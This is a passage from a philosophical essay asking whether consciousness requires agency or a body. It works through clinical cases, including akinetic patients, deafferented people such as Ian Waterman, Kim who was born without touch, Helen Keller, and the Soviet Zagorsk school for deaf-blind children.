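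A recovered patient could be tested on something said at her bedside and not repeated since. If she remembered it, she must at least have taken it in. Levy would still say that her brain might have stored the words without her experiencing them. But anyone who doubts her memory for this reason has to explain why the same doubt does not apply equally to Scott Smith's memories of being paralysed by curare.

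### Capacity and initiative

Most of these patients have not lost agency altogether. *Apathy and the functional anatomy of the prefrontal cortex-basal ganglia circuits* describes Laplane's syndrome as an inability to start one's own thoughts and actions, with a relatively preserved ability to respond to outside demands. *Disconnecting force from money* compares these two abilities directly by having patients squeeze a handgrip, either to produce a force the experimenters asked for or to win an amount of money that depended on how hard they squeezed. The experimenters hypothesized that the patients' brains no longer turned an expected reward into effort.

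Some other people with brain injuries lose less than this. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes people who know what they want to do and talk about their plans, but lack the drive to begin. Laplane's patients, by contrast, seem not to form intentions until someone prompts them. The woman whom Comanducci and colleagues tested with magnetic pulses did not act even when prompted.

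Whether these people are counterexamples depends on whether consciousness is supposed to require exercising agency or only having the capacity for it. The woman on the beach had the capacity, since a word from her parents would probably have got her to move. If she was exercising no agency as she sat in the sun, her feeling of heat shows that experience does not require exercising it. This would also be a problem for the view, associated with O'Shaughnessy and Soteriou, that mental actions help make up wakeful consciousness, unless having the capacity is enough. It is hard to be certain that she performed no mental actions, but given her condition, this is much more believable of her than of a healthy sunbather.

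Capacity is harder to rule out. A sleeping Frenchman can still speak French, even though he must wake up to do it. It is less clear that Richard could speak before he took the pill. If he could not, and if van Erp was right that he saw and heard, he is a better example of consciousness without even the capacity to act. But he could still respond a little, and he may have been doing things in his mind.

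### Consciousness as a way of choosing what to do

Some theorists link consciousness to selecting or controlling action rather than to movement itself. Paralysis is therefore a weak test of their theories, but a loss of will might be a better one.

In *Consciousness in Action* (1998), Susan Hurley argued that perception and intentional action are inseparable, because having a point of view consists in what one perceives depending on what one does, and vice versa. She rejected the view that perception is the mind's input and action its output. The woman on the beach perceived the heat without doing anything about it. Hurley could reply that she was still an agent, even though she wasn't acting, and could have changed what she felt by moving. The case is compatible with Hurley's theory if perception requires only the capacity for intentional action, but contradicts it if every experience must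 be accompanied by an intention.

The neuroscientist Björn Merker argues in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) that a moving animal has to settle together what is around it, what it most needs and what to do next. He thinks consciousness is the arrangement in the upper brainstem that brings these together. Laplane's patients have damage higher in the brain, so Merker can say that this arrangement still works and that a later step fails. But hunger is supposed to compete for control of behaviour. Mr. M's wife said that he would have starved without her, yet patients like him do feel hunger, so hunger doesn't have to make someone eat in order to be felt. The drowsy form of akinetic mutism fits Merker's theory better, because it involves the upper brainstem. But that region also helps to keep people awake, so most other theories would predict the same thing.

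According to the psychologist Ezequiel Morsella, we need consciousness when different systems in the brain would make the muscles do conflicting things. When a swimmer holds her breath, for example, the urge to breathe conflicts with her wish to stay under. Mr. M is almost a test case. He was aware that he needed air, but he didn't swim up and, as far as anyone knows, didn't struggle over whether to. His case doesn't necessarily count against Morsella's theory, which is about what consciousness is for, because consciousness could still occur when it doesn't serve that purpose.

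Defenders of all three theories could point out that these patients lose more than initiative. They also have few or no thoughts and little emotion, as one would expect if experience depended on agency. But the same damage could cause each of these losses separately. And if agency were part of every experience, heat and pain should fade along with grief, but patients say they still feel heat and pain.

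### Blanke and Metzinger on the simplest self

Other researchers think even a sense of self can exist without agency. In *Full-body illusions and minimal phenomenal selfhood*, Blanke and Metzinger (2009) propose that the least someone needs to feel that they are someone is to identify with a body as a whole, feel located somewhere, and have a point from which they see or hear the world. They leave out agency, by which they mean control of the whole body together with the experience of intending and acting. Controlling our bodies in childhood helps this sense of self develop, but they think this control isn't strictly necessary, just as a match can be struck by a machine instead of a hand.

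Their main experimental evidence comes from illusions. In a study by Bigna Lenggenhager and colleagues, people wore a headset that showed their own back, filmed from behind, while an experimenter stroked it. When the strokes they saw matched the strokes they felt, the body in front of them seemed to be theirs, and they thought they were closer to it than they were. The illusion disappeared when the strokes were out of time. The volunteers did not have to do anything, so people's sense of which body is theirs can change without any action.

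The volunteers were able to act throughout, so the illusions do not show that this sense could exist without agency. An illusion could alter the sense without affecting the ability to act, even if the sense depends on that ability. Blanke and Metzinger also describe the minimal self as a representation of the whole body that is "functionally available for global control". Being available for control is different from being used for it, but it sounds like a readiness to act. Blanke and Metzinger nevertheless think that the same kind of self could occur in an artificial system with no means of acting, a much larger claim than the illusions can support.

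Laplane's patients come closer to the case Blanke and Metzinger need, since they may go for hours without directing their bodies or their thoughts. We cannot tell from their reports of heat and empty minds whether their bodies felt like their own during those hours, and asking them at the time would prompt them to direct their thoughts. Researchers could instead try the stroking illusion on them in silence, threaten the body on the screen, and check whether their skin showed the usual reaction to danger. A reaction would not prove that they experienced the body as theirs, but the test would not require them to start anything themselves.

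## People who lose touch, body position or bodily feeling

Laplane's patients could still feel their bodies, even when they did nothing with them. Other people want to act and have working muscles but cannot feel what their limbs are doing, because they have lost some of the nerve signals that carry sensation from the body to the brain. Neurologists call this loss deafferentation. Embodiment here means sensing the body, including its internal organs. The organs matter most to theories like Damasio's, and they are much harder to cut off from the brain than the skin and limbs.

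### What the different nerves carry

Most people can tell with their eyes shut whether their knees are bent. This sense of limb position and movement is called proprioception, and it depends largely on sense organs in the muscles and joints. Touch comes mainly from the skin. Interoception is the sensing of the inner body, such as heartbeat, breath, hunger or a full bladder.

These signals travel along different nerve fibres, so an illness can destroy one kind and spare another. *Innocuous pressure sensation requires A-type afferents but not functional PIEZO2 channels* (Case, Liljencrantz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual division. Thick fibres conduct quickly and carry touch and limb position. Thin fibres are slower and mainly carry pain and temperature, though some respond to gentle stroking. A tight blood-pressure cuff stops the thick fibres working before the thin ones. When five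 healthy volunteers wore one on an arm, they soon could not feel a machine gently squeezing that hand, but they noticed heat on the arm as easily as before.

Signals from the inner organs reach the brain by two main routes. The vagus nerve runs from the heart, lungs and gut straight to the brainstem. Other nerves from the same organs enter the spinal cord, along with those from the skin and limbs. Researchers generally think that the gut's vagal nerves help keep the body's internal conditions steady, while its spinal nerves detect inflammation and produce pain (Servin-Vences, Lam and colleagues, 2023, *PIEZO2 in somatosensory neurons controls gastrointestinal transit*).

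### Ian Waterman and GL

Ian Waterman, whom researchers call IW, was 19 when he caught an infection. His immune system probably reacted by attacking his thick sensory fibres, and he lost light touch and the sense of limb position from the neck down. The nerves to his muscles were undamaged, but at first he could not control his movements because he could not tell what his limbs were doing without looking.

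Over several years he taught himself to move again by watching his limbs and planning each movement. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* reports that he has to think about everything he does, even sitting. He cannot move if he cannot think, so a head cold can send him to bed.

The woman known as GL had a similar illness at 31 and lost feeling from the mouth down, including in her neck muscles. She never regained the ability to walk unaided and gave up trying because it took so much effort, according to *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*.

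Both kept their sense of balance, and doctors found that they could still feel pain and temperature. *The importance of visual control and biomechanics* reports that later tests found some impairment in Waterman's sense of pain. When Case's group inflated a cuff around their calves, the two noticed it only at more than ten times the usual pressure. Healthy people start to feel pain at about that pressure, so the two were probably noticing the pain.

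In an earlier experiment, Waterman and GL could detect slow, gentle brushing of the skin when asked to guess, even though they were not aware of feeling it. The brain can therefore use a signal from the body that the person does not feel, which matters when the missing signals come from the heart or gut.

Waterman and GL have taken part in research for decades and are as plainly conscious as anyone. *The Effect of Chronic Deafferentation on Mental Imagery* (ter Horst, Cole and colleagues, 2012) reports that, in a task that involved rotating images in his mind, Waterman was worse than other people at imagining movement but better at visual imagery. So signals from the limbs help to maintain the ability to imagine movement, but a person can be conscious without them.

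GL's case also bears on Noë's view that inverting lenses make people experientially blind at first. Most people find it hard to trace a shape while looking at it in a mirror, because what they see conflicts with what they feel their hand doing. Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues (2021) recount in *The role of somatosensation in automatic visuo-motor control* that GL traced a star quickly on her first attempt. Waterman traced smooth shapes faster than healthy people but, like them, slowed down at corners. If reversing the view disrupted vision itself, GL should have had as much trouble as anyone. Her success suggests that the difficulty comes partly from a conflict between sight and the felt position of the hand, which fits Prinz's account better than Noë's. This is only modest support for Prinz, because a mirror reverses only the drawing, whereas the lenses reverse everything in view.

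When a head cold stops Waterman from concentrating, he can no longer move, whereas other people can walk while thinking about something else. This is some evidence that he moves because of conscious planning. But planning and attention belong to what Block calls access consciousness, so the case does not show that experience itself causes his movements.

### People born without working PIEZO2

Waterman had felt touch for 19 years before his illness, and GL for 31, so their experience might still draw on that history, which people born without touch don't have.

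PIEZO2 is a protein in sensory nerve cells that produces an electrical signal when something presses or stretches the cell. In 2016 Alexander Chesler and colleagues described two unrelated patients, aged nine and 19, whose PIEZO2 did not seem to work. According to *“Sixth sense” may be more than just a feeling (2016)*, a news release from the US National Institutes of Health, they could walk with difficulty, but when the researchers blindfolded them, they staggered and would have fallen if nobody had held them. They were also worse than other people at telling which way someone had moved one of their joints.

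Both patients felt pain, itch and temperature normally, and their cognitive abilities were typical for their age. They could also feel brushing on hairy skin, which most people find pleasant, but one said it felt prickly.

Case and colleagues later found that people who lack the protein PIEZO2 felt gentle squeezing of the leg about as well as healthy volunteers, whereas Waterman and GL could not feel it at all. PIEZO2 therefore cannot be the only protein that lets people feel pressure. People who lack it have a narrower loss than it first seemed and still receive a good deal of information from their limbs.

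The loss also extends to the inner body. Servin-Vences and colleagues collected medical histories from twelve people without working PIEZO2. Six had trouble feeling their own bowel movements and relied on sound, smell or sight to know whether they had finished. Earlier research had shown that PIEZO2 also helps detect when the bladder fills and the lungs inflate. *PIEZO2 and perineal mechanosensation are essential for sexual function* describes five adults whose bodies responded slowly, weakly or not at all to gentle genital touch, although erotic thoughts or videos could arouse them. None of the five had cognitive difficulties.

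These people have lacked much of their sense of touch and body position, and some feeling from inside the body, since birth. They can describe their experiences to researchers. But they have always been able to feel pain, temperature and pressure.

### Kim, who has never felt touch

*Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development*, a preprint by Mason, Reder and colleagues (2024), describes a woman known as Kim who was born unable to feel touch, temperature or pain anywhere on the surface of her body. When surgeons took a piece of nerve from her leg in early childhood, she did not react to the cut, and they found the nerve's sheaths were empty. At school she picked up a pizza pan straight from the oven and did not realize she had burned herself until she saw the blisters hours later.

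Kim was 44 when psychologists tested her. She has above-average intelligence and a law degree, and she has kept friends from school and college. Her sight, hearing and balance are normal, and she has a little feeling inside her mouth. She uses a wheelchair because she cannot stand or walk independently.

According to one theory, a fetus first feels that it has a body when its limbs touch each other or the womb, and a sense of self grows from this. Kim seems to be a counterexample, since Mason's group found that she has a strong sense of self and of her own body. In Neuroscience News' *How the Human Brain May Tap Into Visual Cues*, Mason says that Kim has found another way to form a sense of herself, and adds, "You have to be located somewhere." Blanke and Metzinger also include location in the simplest self. Kim apparently relies on vision for much of her sense of location, because she finds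 the dark very disorienting and says that she cannot feel where she is.

Miall and colleagues noticed hints that Kim performs some movements automatically, while Waterman has to supervise his. If they are right, not everyone without touch may need to concentrate constantly in order to move. Waterman may need to because he lost touch after his brain had learned to depend on it.

Kim's present experience cannot draw on touch she felt in the past, except perhaps the little touch she has in her mouth. But she grew up seeing, hearing and sensing the motion of her head, so a theorist could still hold that she needed some sense of her own movement.

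### Theories about regulating the inner body

Damasio and the neuroscientist Anil Seth base consciousness on the body in a different way. Both start from the fact that an animal dies if its temperature, blood chemistry or other internal conditions move too far from normal. Damasio thinks that feelings such as hunger and pain arise as the brain maps these conditions in order to control them. Seth describes emotions as the brain's best guesses about the state of the body. Both think that this sort of feeling underlies the rest of conscious experience.

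Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, argues more broadly for biological naturalism, the view that consciousness depends on being alive, though perhaps not all living systems are conscious. He allows that life need not be based on carbon, and gives metabolism as an example of a biological process that depends on particular materials and is not just a computation.

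Losing touch hardly affects any of this. People use touch mainly to sense the things they come into contact with, and position sense to keep track of their limbs. Neither sense detects blood sugar. Waterman's brain has gone on regulating his heartbeat, temperature and digestion since he was 19, and he is fully alive in the sense enactivists require.

Kim is a harder case because she rarely feels anything inside her body. When she does, the sensation is unpleasant and worries her. She is also afraid that her appendix could burst without her noticing. She still has ordinary emotions and can describe them easily. Anger, she says, feels like "a war in [her] head". When she is anxious, her mind races and she keeps wanting to swallow and tighten her muscles, but she does not mention a pounding heart or sweaty hands.

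If a person had to feel the state of their heart and gut to be conscious, Kim would rarely be conscious. But Damasio could say that she has a constant background feeling of being alive, which is too steady to pick out and describe, or that signals from her organs reach her brain without her feeling them, as the brushing seems to have reached Waterman's. Mason's group mainly tested the nerves of her skin and limbs, so nobody knows how much information her brain gets from her organs. Her brain and gut can affect each other, since anxiety made her vomit as a teenager.

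Damasio has long held that the brain can sometimes simulate a change in the body without the change happening. He could also reply that this simulation produces the feeling, so Kim could have normal emotions even if few signals from the body reached the brain. But the more the simulation contributes to the experience, the less the body itself does. If a simulation could produce the whole experience, the body would be at most a cause of it, as Block believes.

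### What spinal cord injury changes in thought

A person whose spinal cord is severed cannot feel or move the body below the injury. After an injury in the upper neck, the person can feel little below the neck. Moro, Scandola and Aglioti (2022), in *What the study of spinal cord injured patients can tell us*, regard spinal cord injuries as an unusually good test of theories about the body and thought, because they do not directly damage the brain.

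The reported changes are small, but they often affect the disconnected parts of the body. In one experiment, people with paralysed legs saw a picture of a man making a movement and then picked the same picture from a pair. They did worse than healthy people only when the two pictures differed in the lower half of the body. Those who regularly played sport were especially good at telling apart movements of the upper body.

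People with these injuries are also worse at imagining a movement as if they were making it themselves, although they can picture someone else making it as well as other people can. Many still report walking in their dreams. People also respond differently to things in a zone close to the body. In people with paralysed legs, this zone had shrunk around the feet, but it recovered after someone else moved their legs for 15 minutes.

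These findings show that signals from the body affect how people perceive bodies and the space around them. Moro and colleagues think that findings like these also support O'Regan and Noë's view that such signals are part of experience. But we would also expect the recovery after 15 minutes if the signals were a cause of experience rather than part of it. The people in the picture experiment could see both pictures and had only become worse at comparing them. Moro and colleagues note that such changes can occur without any change in vision.

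### Emotion after spinal cord injury

In the 1880s the psychologist William James proposed that an emotion is the feeling of changes in the body. He thought that a frightened man's fear consists in feeling his heart pound and the other changes, rather than being their cause, as we usually assume. Damasio's theory draws heavily on this idea. If James was right, a spinal cord injury should weaken emotion, and a higher injury should weaken it more because it disconnects more of the body from the brain.

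In a 1966 study, the psychologist George Hohmann asked men with spinal cord injuries to compare their feelings before and after the injury. They described weaker anger and fear afterwards, especially if the injury was high on the spinal cord. In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues looked for the same weakening and largely failed to find it.

Hohmann's method alone could have produced a decline. His subjects had to remember how angry or afraid they used to be, often when they were much younger, and a man may lose his temper less at forty than at twenty even without an injury. Both studies also relied on people's own descriptions, and one person may call anger intense because his heart pounds, another because he has violent thoughts. Kim's war in her head would presumably count as intense anger, but James would have recognized little of it as a bodily feeling.

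Even if Hohmann was right, his patients were still conscious and still felt emotions. We would expect weaker emotion whether bodily signals were one part of emotion or one of its causes. Chwalisz and colleagues' result is more of a problem for James, because on his theory people who receive far fewer signals from the body should feel noticeably less emotion.

### The signals that still reach the brain

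A defender of James or Damasio can answer that even a high spinal injury leaves many bodily signals intact. The vagus nerve bypasses the spinal cord, so it still carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut to the brain. The brain also still receives sensations from the face, such as those of blushing, frowning and clenching the jaw.

This reply is reasonable but easy to exaggerate. Moro and colleagues say that spinal injury does not affect signals from the inner organs, but this can be true only of signals that bypass the cord. The spinal nerves from the gut help regulate how fast food moves through it, as well as causing pain. When Servin-Vences and colleagues removed PIEZO2 from these nerves in mice, food moved through the gut too fast, whereas removing it from vagal nerves did not change the speed. A high spinal injury therefore takes away some of the information that the brain and spinal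 cord normally use to regulate the body.

Defenders should also say how much of the remaining information is enough. If any amount is enough, results like those of Chwalisz and colleagues could never count against their view. Hohmann's comparison of high and low spinal injuries was a good idea because it tested a prediction about the amount, though his evidence for that prediction was weak.

*A Case of Absence of All Sensation* (Roberts, 1919) describes a soldier in the Canadian army who seemed to have lost even more. He was intelligent but felt no touch, pain or temperature, and surgeons had repaired two hernias without an anaesthetic. He was apparently never hungry or thirsty and seemed to lack most of the common emotions. If this is accurate, his case supports the view that emotion depends on feeling the inside of the body, but it also shows that someone can see, hear and hold a conversation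 without bodily feeling.

There is good reason to doubt it. The suggested diagnosis was spinal cord disease combined with hysteria, then the medical term for physical symptoms with a psychological cause. The soldier said he could not tell whether his arms were moving without looking, yet he could walk across a room with his eyes closed. Chesler's patients, who really had lost much of their position sense, could barely stay upright blindfolded. If the soldier's symptoms were psychological, signals from his body were still reaching his brain.

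The brain also gets information about the body without using sensory nerves. Some of its own cells respond to hormones, sugar and carbon dioxide in the blood. In Banzett's experiment, paralysed volunteers felt desperate for air when their carbon dioxide rose. Some of the cells that detect such a rise are in the brainstem, so the brain could still sense an urgent need to breathe even if someone had lost both the vagus nerve and the spinal cord.

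## People who cannot see, or can neither see nor hear

Unlike Kim, who has never felt touch and depends on her eyes to know where she is, people who can neither see nor hear learn about the world mainly through touch and smell. In this section, embodiment means having senses that inform the brain about the outside world. Agency mostly means bodily movement, because a Soviet school for deaf-blind children became famous as supposed proof that children acquire minds by learning to use their hands.

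### Losing one kind of experience

No theorist in this dispute thinks that consciousness requires sight, but blind people show in detail what losing one kind of experience involves.

People who go blind as adults may keep having visual experiences. The Australian psychologist Zoltan Torey, who lost his sight in an accident at 21, trained his visual imagination so well that he could replace the guttering on his house by himself. Others lose their mental images too. The theologian John Hull, who went blind in his forties, struggled after a few years to picture even his family's faces. People who lose their sight after the age of about seven usually still see in their dreams, whereas people blind from birth dream of sounds, touches, smells and tastes. Visual experience can therefore continue without working eyes, though it seems to require that they once worked.

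In his *Letter on the Blind* (1749), the French philosopher Denis Diderot described a man from Puiseaux who had never seen. The man thought that air affects the eye much as a stick affects the hand. When Diderot asked whether he would like to be able to see, he said he would just as soon have longer arms, because he would learn more about the moon with his hands than other people did with their eyes and telescopes. He had no visual experience, but he was curious, opinionated and plainly conscious.

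People blind from birth can also know a good deal about how things look. In 2019 Marina Bedny and her colleagues asked 20 adults who were born blind and groups of sighted adults to sort animals by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind and sighted groups largely agreed about shape and texture but disagreed about colour. This is surprising if blind people learn about appearance mainly from descriptions, since sighted people find colour the easiest of the three to put into words. Bedny's group thinks blind people infer much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is, reasoning, for instance, that a bat must have fur because it is a mammal. A blind person may also have heard that elephants are grey, and would then know something about grey things without ever having seen grey.

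All of this is consistent with the sensorimotor theory. Noë uses a blind person tapping around a room as his model of perception, and the man from Puiseaux explained sight in much the same way. Blindness removes sensorimotor skills along with the experiences they are supposed to make possible, so it can't be used to test whether those experiences consist in the skills.

### Laura Bridgman and Helen Keller

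People who are both deaf and blind lack the two senses that tell most of us about distant things. *Awakening to Life* (Meshcheryakov, 1974), by the psychologist who later ran the Soviet work, calls Laura Bridgman the first deaf-blind person to receive special instruction. When she was two, scarlet fever destroyed her sight and hearing and most of her smell and taste. The American doctor Samuel Gridley Howe brought her to his school for the blind in Boston when she was seven. He gave her everyday objects, such as a spoon and a key, labelled with their names in raised letters, and she gradually learned to read, write and express simple ideas.

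Touch was almost the only sense Bridgman had left for exploring the world, and Kim lacks it. Their cases show that a person can be conscious without touch, or without sight and hearing, but they do not show that consciousness could survive without any senses.

Helen Keller became much more famous than Bridgman. Meshcheryakov says she fell ill at two, as Bridgman did, but Keller herself put it at nineteen months. Her teacher, Anne Sullivan, arrived when Keller was six and spelled words into her hand. About a month later, at a water pump, Keller realized that the finger movements in her palm were the name of the water running over her other hand. She graduated from college and wrote several books. The mathematician Alan Turing later cited her as evidence that education requires only some means of two-way communication.

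Writers of the time often described such pupils as imprisoned souls waiting for a word to wake them. Charles Dickens, who met Bridgman, imagined her in a marble cell with one hand reaching through a chink. Meshcheryakov thinks this idea distorted both histories. He argues that Sullivan's own notes show Keller's mind developed gradually, and that the story of a sudden awakening was a concession to popular belief.

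### What Keller remembered

Keller writes in *The World I Live In* (1908) that before Sullivan came, she lived in "a world that was a no-world". She calls this an "unconscious, yet conscious time of nothingness". She says she did not know that she lived, acted or desired, and that she "had neither will nor intellect". She writes that consciousness first existed for her once she had learned what "I" and "me" meant.

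Some of these phrases, read literally, mean that a six-year-old who ran about the house had no experience. But in the same passage Keller says she had a mind that made her feel "anger, satisfaction, desire". She also describes what wanting ice cream was like, recalling that she had a delicious taste on her tongue and felt the handle of the freezer turning in her hand.

Keller certainly lived and acted during those years, although she says she did not know it. If she could live without knowing that she lived, she could also desire things without knowing that she desired them. She seems to have lacked the ability to think about herself as someone with a life, actions and desires. She was not conscious in O'Regan's higher-order sense, but she did have experience.

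Her memories may be unreliable. She published them at 28, more than twenty years after Sullivan arrived. By then she had heard her family's stories about her childhood and knew the popular image of the sleeping soul, which might have led her to exaggerate the nothingness. She says she remembers the period through "tactual memory", meaning memory of touch and bodily movement, which might preserve what her hands did better than what she felt.

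Other people could observe the signs she invented, however. In her earlier book *The Story of My Life* (1903), Keller says that she pulled people when she wanted them to come and pushed them when she wanted them to go. She asked for bread by imitating cutting and buttering slices, and for ice cream by pretending to work the freezer and shivering. Her mother understood many of these signs, and Keller flew into rages when people failed to understand her. Anyone who suspects that her brain produced all this without any experience would have to suspect the same of any toddler who points at food and screams.

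Keller's signs make it very likely that she was conscious before she had any formal teaching. They also cast doubt on her claim that she had no will, because a child who mimes turning a freezer so that her mother will make ice cream is acting for a goal. If the claim were true, she would be a better example than Laplane's patients of someone with strong feelings and no agency. Her case is evidence that consciousness does not require self-reflection, and perhaps not much language either, but it does not show that consciousness can exist without action.

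She had also seen and heard for nineteen months and had begun to talk, and she says she kept a sound for "water" after losing her other words. Someone deaf and blind from birth would be a stronger case. Meshcheryakov mentions one, Marie Heurtin, whom nuns at Larnay in France taught successfully in the 1890s. In the usual story, she was devoted to a small pocket knife, and a nun took it away and returned it only when she made a sign for it. If so, she cared about an object before she had a sign for it. Most of what people know about her comes from one admiring book by a religious writer, and nobody could have measured a baby's sight and hearing precisely at the time. But if the accounts are right, a person can be conscious without drawing on any past experience of sight or sound.

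### The Zagorsk school

Ivan Sokolyansky, who founded deaf-blind education in the Soviet Union, opened a small clinic in Kharkov in the 1920s. Soviet police arrested him twice in the 1930s, and in 1938 the Ukrainian government closed the clinic on the grounds that deaf-blind children were mentally retarded. *The Meshcheryakov Experiment* (Bakhurst and Padden, 1991) reports that seven of its ten pupils died in the Second World War. A former pupil, Olga Skorokhodova, became a well-known writer.

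Alexander Meshcheryakov learned Sokolyansky's methods and helped persuade the state to open a boarding school for deaf-blind children at Zagorsk, near Moscow, in 1963. His book draws on the teaching of fifty pupils there and of an experimental group at an institute in Moscow. Children qualified for the school if they had too little sight and hearing for ordinary teaching methods, even if they were not completely deaf and blind.

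Bakhurst and Padden quote descriptions of deafblind children before they received any teaching. Some sat in one place for hours and did not explore objects with their hands. They let their needs build up until they exploded with rage. Meshcheryakov said that they had no interest in communicating and even had to be taught to smile. Bakhurst and Padden point out that the evidence was fragmentary and came partly from parents' recollections, and that few children matched the description completely. Most had already learned something at home, as Keller had.

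Meshcheryakov's teachers began with the child's need for food. A girl called Nina, who was at least four, let people pour food into her mouth but did nothing to help. Her teacher poured in the first spoonful, then put the next one in her mouth and waited until she took the food with her upper lip. Later Nina had to suck the food in, and then to respond to the spoon on her lower lip or to the smell and warmth of food that was not yet touching her. Each step could take weeks.

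Once a child could do simple things, the teaching turned to what Meshcheryakov called joint activity. An adult dressing a child would guide the child's hands through the movements. In time the child began to make some of them unaided but got stuck on the difficult parts. Adult and child now had separate jobs and needed a way to coordinate them. Their first signs came from the task itself, such as lifting a cupped hand to the mouth to mean "drink". The child then learned to make these gestures without performing the action, and later to recognize Russian words spelled out in the palm.

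In this approach, language grows out of things that people already do together. Diderot had also recommended a language of touch for deaf-blind people, but as a way to get ideas into a mind deprived of them. Meshcheryakov thought there was not yet a human mind to receive them. The Russian title of his book means *Blind-deaf Children*, but his English publisher called it *Awakening to Life*, which suggests the theory he was attacking, that a mind is already there.

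### Ilyenkov's claim

The philosopher Evald Ilyenkov, a friend of Meshcheryakov's from university, made the school famous. His 1975 talk about it appeared in English as *A Contribution to a Conversation About Meshcheriakov* (Ilyenkov, 2007). He said that a child born deaf and blind begins with a "complete absence of mind" and resembles a rubber plant. In his account, the child breathes, digests and grows, but will starve with food ten centimetres from its mouth. Since the child's brain is medically normal, he concluded that a normal brain is not enough to produce a mind.

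His argument can be set out in steps:

1. Before teaching, the deaf-blind child has a normal brain but no mind.
2. Learning to move towards food gives the child an animal mind.
3. Learning to use human things, such as a spoon, gives the child a human mind.
4. So the human mind comes entirely from action with objects that people have made, and none of it is innate.

The spoon matters in this argument because neither hunger nor porridge determines how to use one. At first the child finds the spoon a nuisance and tries to push its face into the bowl. To eat with a spoon, the child has to move its hand in a way that other people invented. Ilyenkov compared this to being in a stuffy room. An animal tries to get out, but a person opens a window, which we know how to do because someone designed windows that open.

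The first step is much less secure than Ilyenkov thought. He says the child has organic needs and can smell when milk is nearby. In a 1977 article he allowed that an untaught deaf-blind person has primitive sensations of their body and its physical states, but no picture of the outside world. A creature that feels hungry or cold is conscious. *Zagorsk Experiment and the Fate of the Scientist* (Sorokin, Darinskaia and colleagues, 2024) notes that people in the Soviet debate often used "consciousness" to mean the mind in general. Ilyenkov's child may have lacked most of what he meant by a mind, but his description still allows it to have experience.

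A child who does not reach for food may still feel hunger, just as the young woman on the beach felt the sun burning her but did not move. The children's rages when a need became extreme are also easier to explain if the children felt something. From the first spoonful, the teachers relied on the child's need for food, so they probably relied on experience the child already had.

Jacobs (2025), who is sympathetic to Ilyenkov, says Ilyenkov saw deaf-blind children as proof that personality arises from social interaction. That claim is more plausible than the claim about consciousness, because personality includes habits, values and a view of oneself, which people acquire partly from one another.

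### Who the four graduates were

In 1977 four pupils of the school graduated in psychology from Moscow State University. Sorokin and colleagues report that none of them had been deaf and blind from birth, but Ilyenkov presented them as proof of his theory, and the press celebrated a triumph of Soviet science.

| Graduate | Sight | Hearing | Age on entering Zagorsk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Suvorov | Much worse by 4 | Worse by 9 | About 11 |
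| Yuri Lerner | Lost at 4 | Lost at 7 | 17 |
| Natalia Korneeva | First problems at 2½ | Began to fail by 11 | 13 |
| Sergei Sirotkin | Lost at 5 | Impaired from birth | 14 |

The philosopher David Dubrovsky, who had been arguing with Ilyenkov since 1968 about the role of genes and the brain, accused him of fraud. In *To the 50th anniversary of debates with E.V. Ilyenkov* (2023), Dubrovsky repeats the charge and says that all four had developed speech and years of conscious experience before they lost their sight and hearing. Two still had some hearing and the other two some sight, and Suvorov and Lerner could travel around Moscow alone on public transport. Yet Ilyenkov, as Dubrovsky quotes him, told a newspaper in 1977 that they had once had "neither mind nor self-consciousness". Sirotkin, one of the four, joined the critics and said that Ilyenkov had knowingly hidden the facts to protect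 his theory.

Others have defended Ilyenkov's honesty. Yuri Pushchaev, whose defence Dubrovsky discusses, argues that Ilyenkov made a mistake but did not set out to deceive. Meshcheryakov had published the pupils' histories, and he and Ilyenkov believed that a child who became deaf and blind early would fall back to the state of a child born deaf and blind. Dubrovsky answers that these four pupils did not lose both senses early, and that specialists reject the comparison anyway. Bakhurst and Padden stress that no Soviet journal of the 1970s would have published Ilyenkov's articles unless they praised Soviet achievements, and that he was trying to get funding for the school.

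Ilyenkov's motives are hard to judge from such accounts. Dubrovsky had good reason to resent the affair, because the Communist Party's main theoretical journal attacked him in 1980 and he nearly lost his job. But the ages in the table come from writers who admire the Zagorsk work, and those ages are enough to refute the claim that these four people's minds began at the school. Lerner arrived at 17 and had already followed a primary-school curriculum at home.

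Bakhurst and Padden's more important criticism is that Dubrovsky and his allies accept the weakest part of Ilyenkov's reasoning, which is that success with pupils deaf and blind from birth would have proved the mind to be a social product. It would not have proved this, because someone who believes in innate mental abilities can say that extreme isolation keeps those abilities from developing and that teaching lets them develop.

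The critics made a similar mistake when they argued that the graduates' success showed their innate gifts. All four were talented and hard-working, but so are many people whose teachers fail them. Neither side had a comparison that could separate the effects of talent, teaching and early experience. Despite the weakness of Ilyenkov's argument, Bakhurst and Padden consider Meshcheryakov's work one of the finest applications of Soviet psychology to education.

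Sirotkin also said that deaf-blind children spontaneously develop gestures for talking to one another, and that Meshcheryakov and his followers neglected these because they regarded gesture as primitive. The quarrel largely overshadowed this claim, but if children can do this without adult instruction, they contribute more to their own development than Ilyenkov allowed.

### A cause of the mind or a part of it?

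If Ilyenkov was right that no child develops a human mind without using objects alongside other people, such activity would be a causal condition for having a human mind, and perhaps a necessary one. It would not follow that the activity is part of the mind.

Ilyenkov argues for the stronger conclusion that action is a constituent of the mind and the brain is merely its material. He calls the work of the hand the "substance" of the human mind and says that the brain's inborn structure is only an external condition for it, like things outside the body. He compares the mind to money, whose value, in Marx's theory, consists in labour, not in gold or paper. He thinks that someone who studied only the brain would learn little about the mind, just as someone who studied only the metal in a coin would never find out what makes it money.

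The comparison with money shows how something can depend on more than the material it is made of. A castaway's banknotes are worthless on an empty island because nobody there will accept them, although the paper has not changed. But sunburn hurts the castaway as much there as it would at home. Experience does not seem to depend on present dealings with other people the way the value of money does.

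Smith under curare and Bauby after his stroke went on thinking, although they could hardly move or could not move at all. Ilyenkov dismisses as absurd the idea that mental phenomena could emerge in an unmoving body or device. He could reply that Smith's and Bauby's minds had emerged earlier, when they could move. That is reasonable, but it treats movement as a past cause of their minds.

He had a better reply in the idea of internalization, which he and Meshcheryakov took from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. On this view, actions that a child first performs with its hands and with other people later take place in the head. Bauby would then still have been acting when he edited sentences in his memory. But this action is mental and no longer involves the hand. The Zagorsk work cannot show that experience consists in mental action, because nobody there tested whether pupils still felt anything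 when they were not acting mentally.

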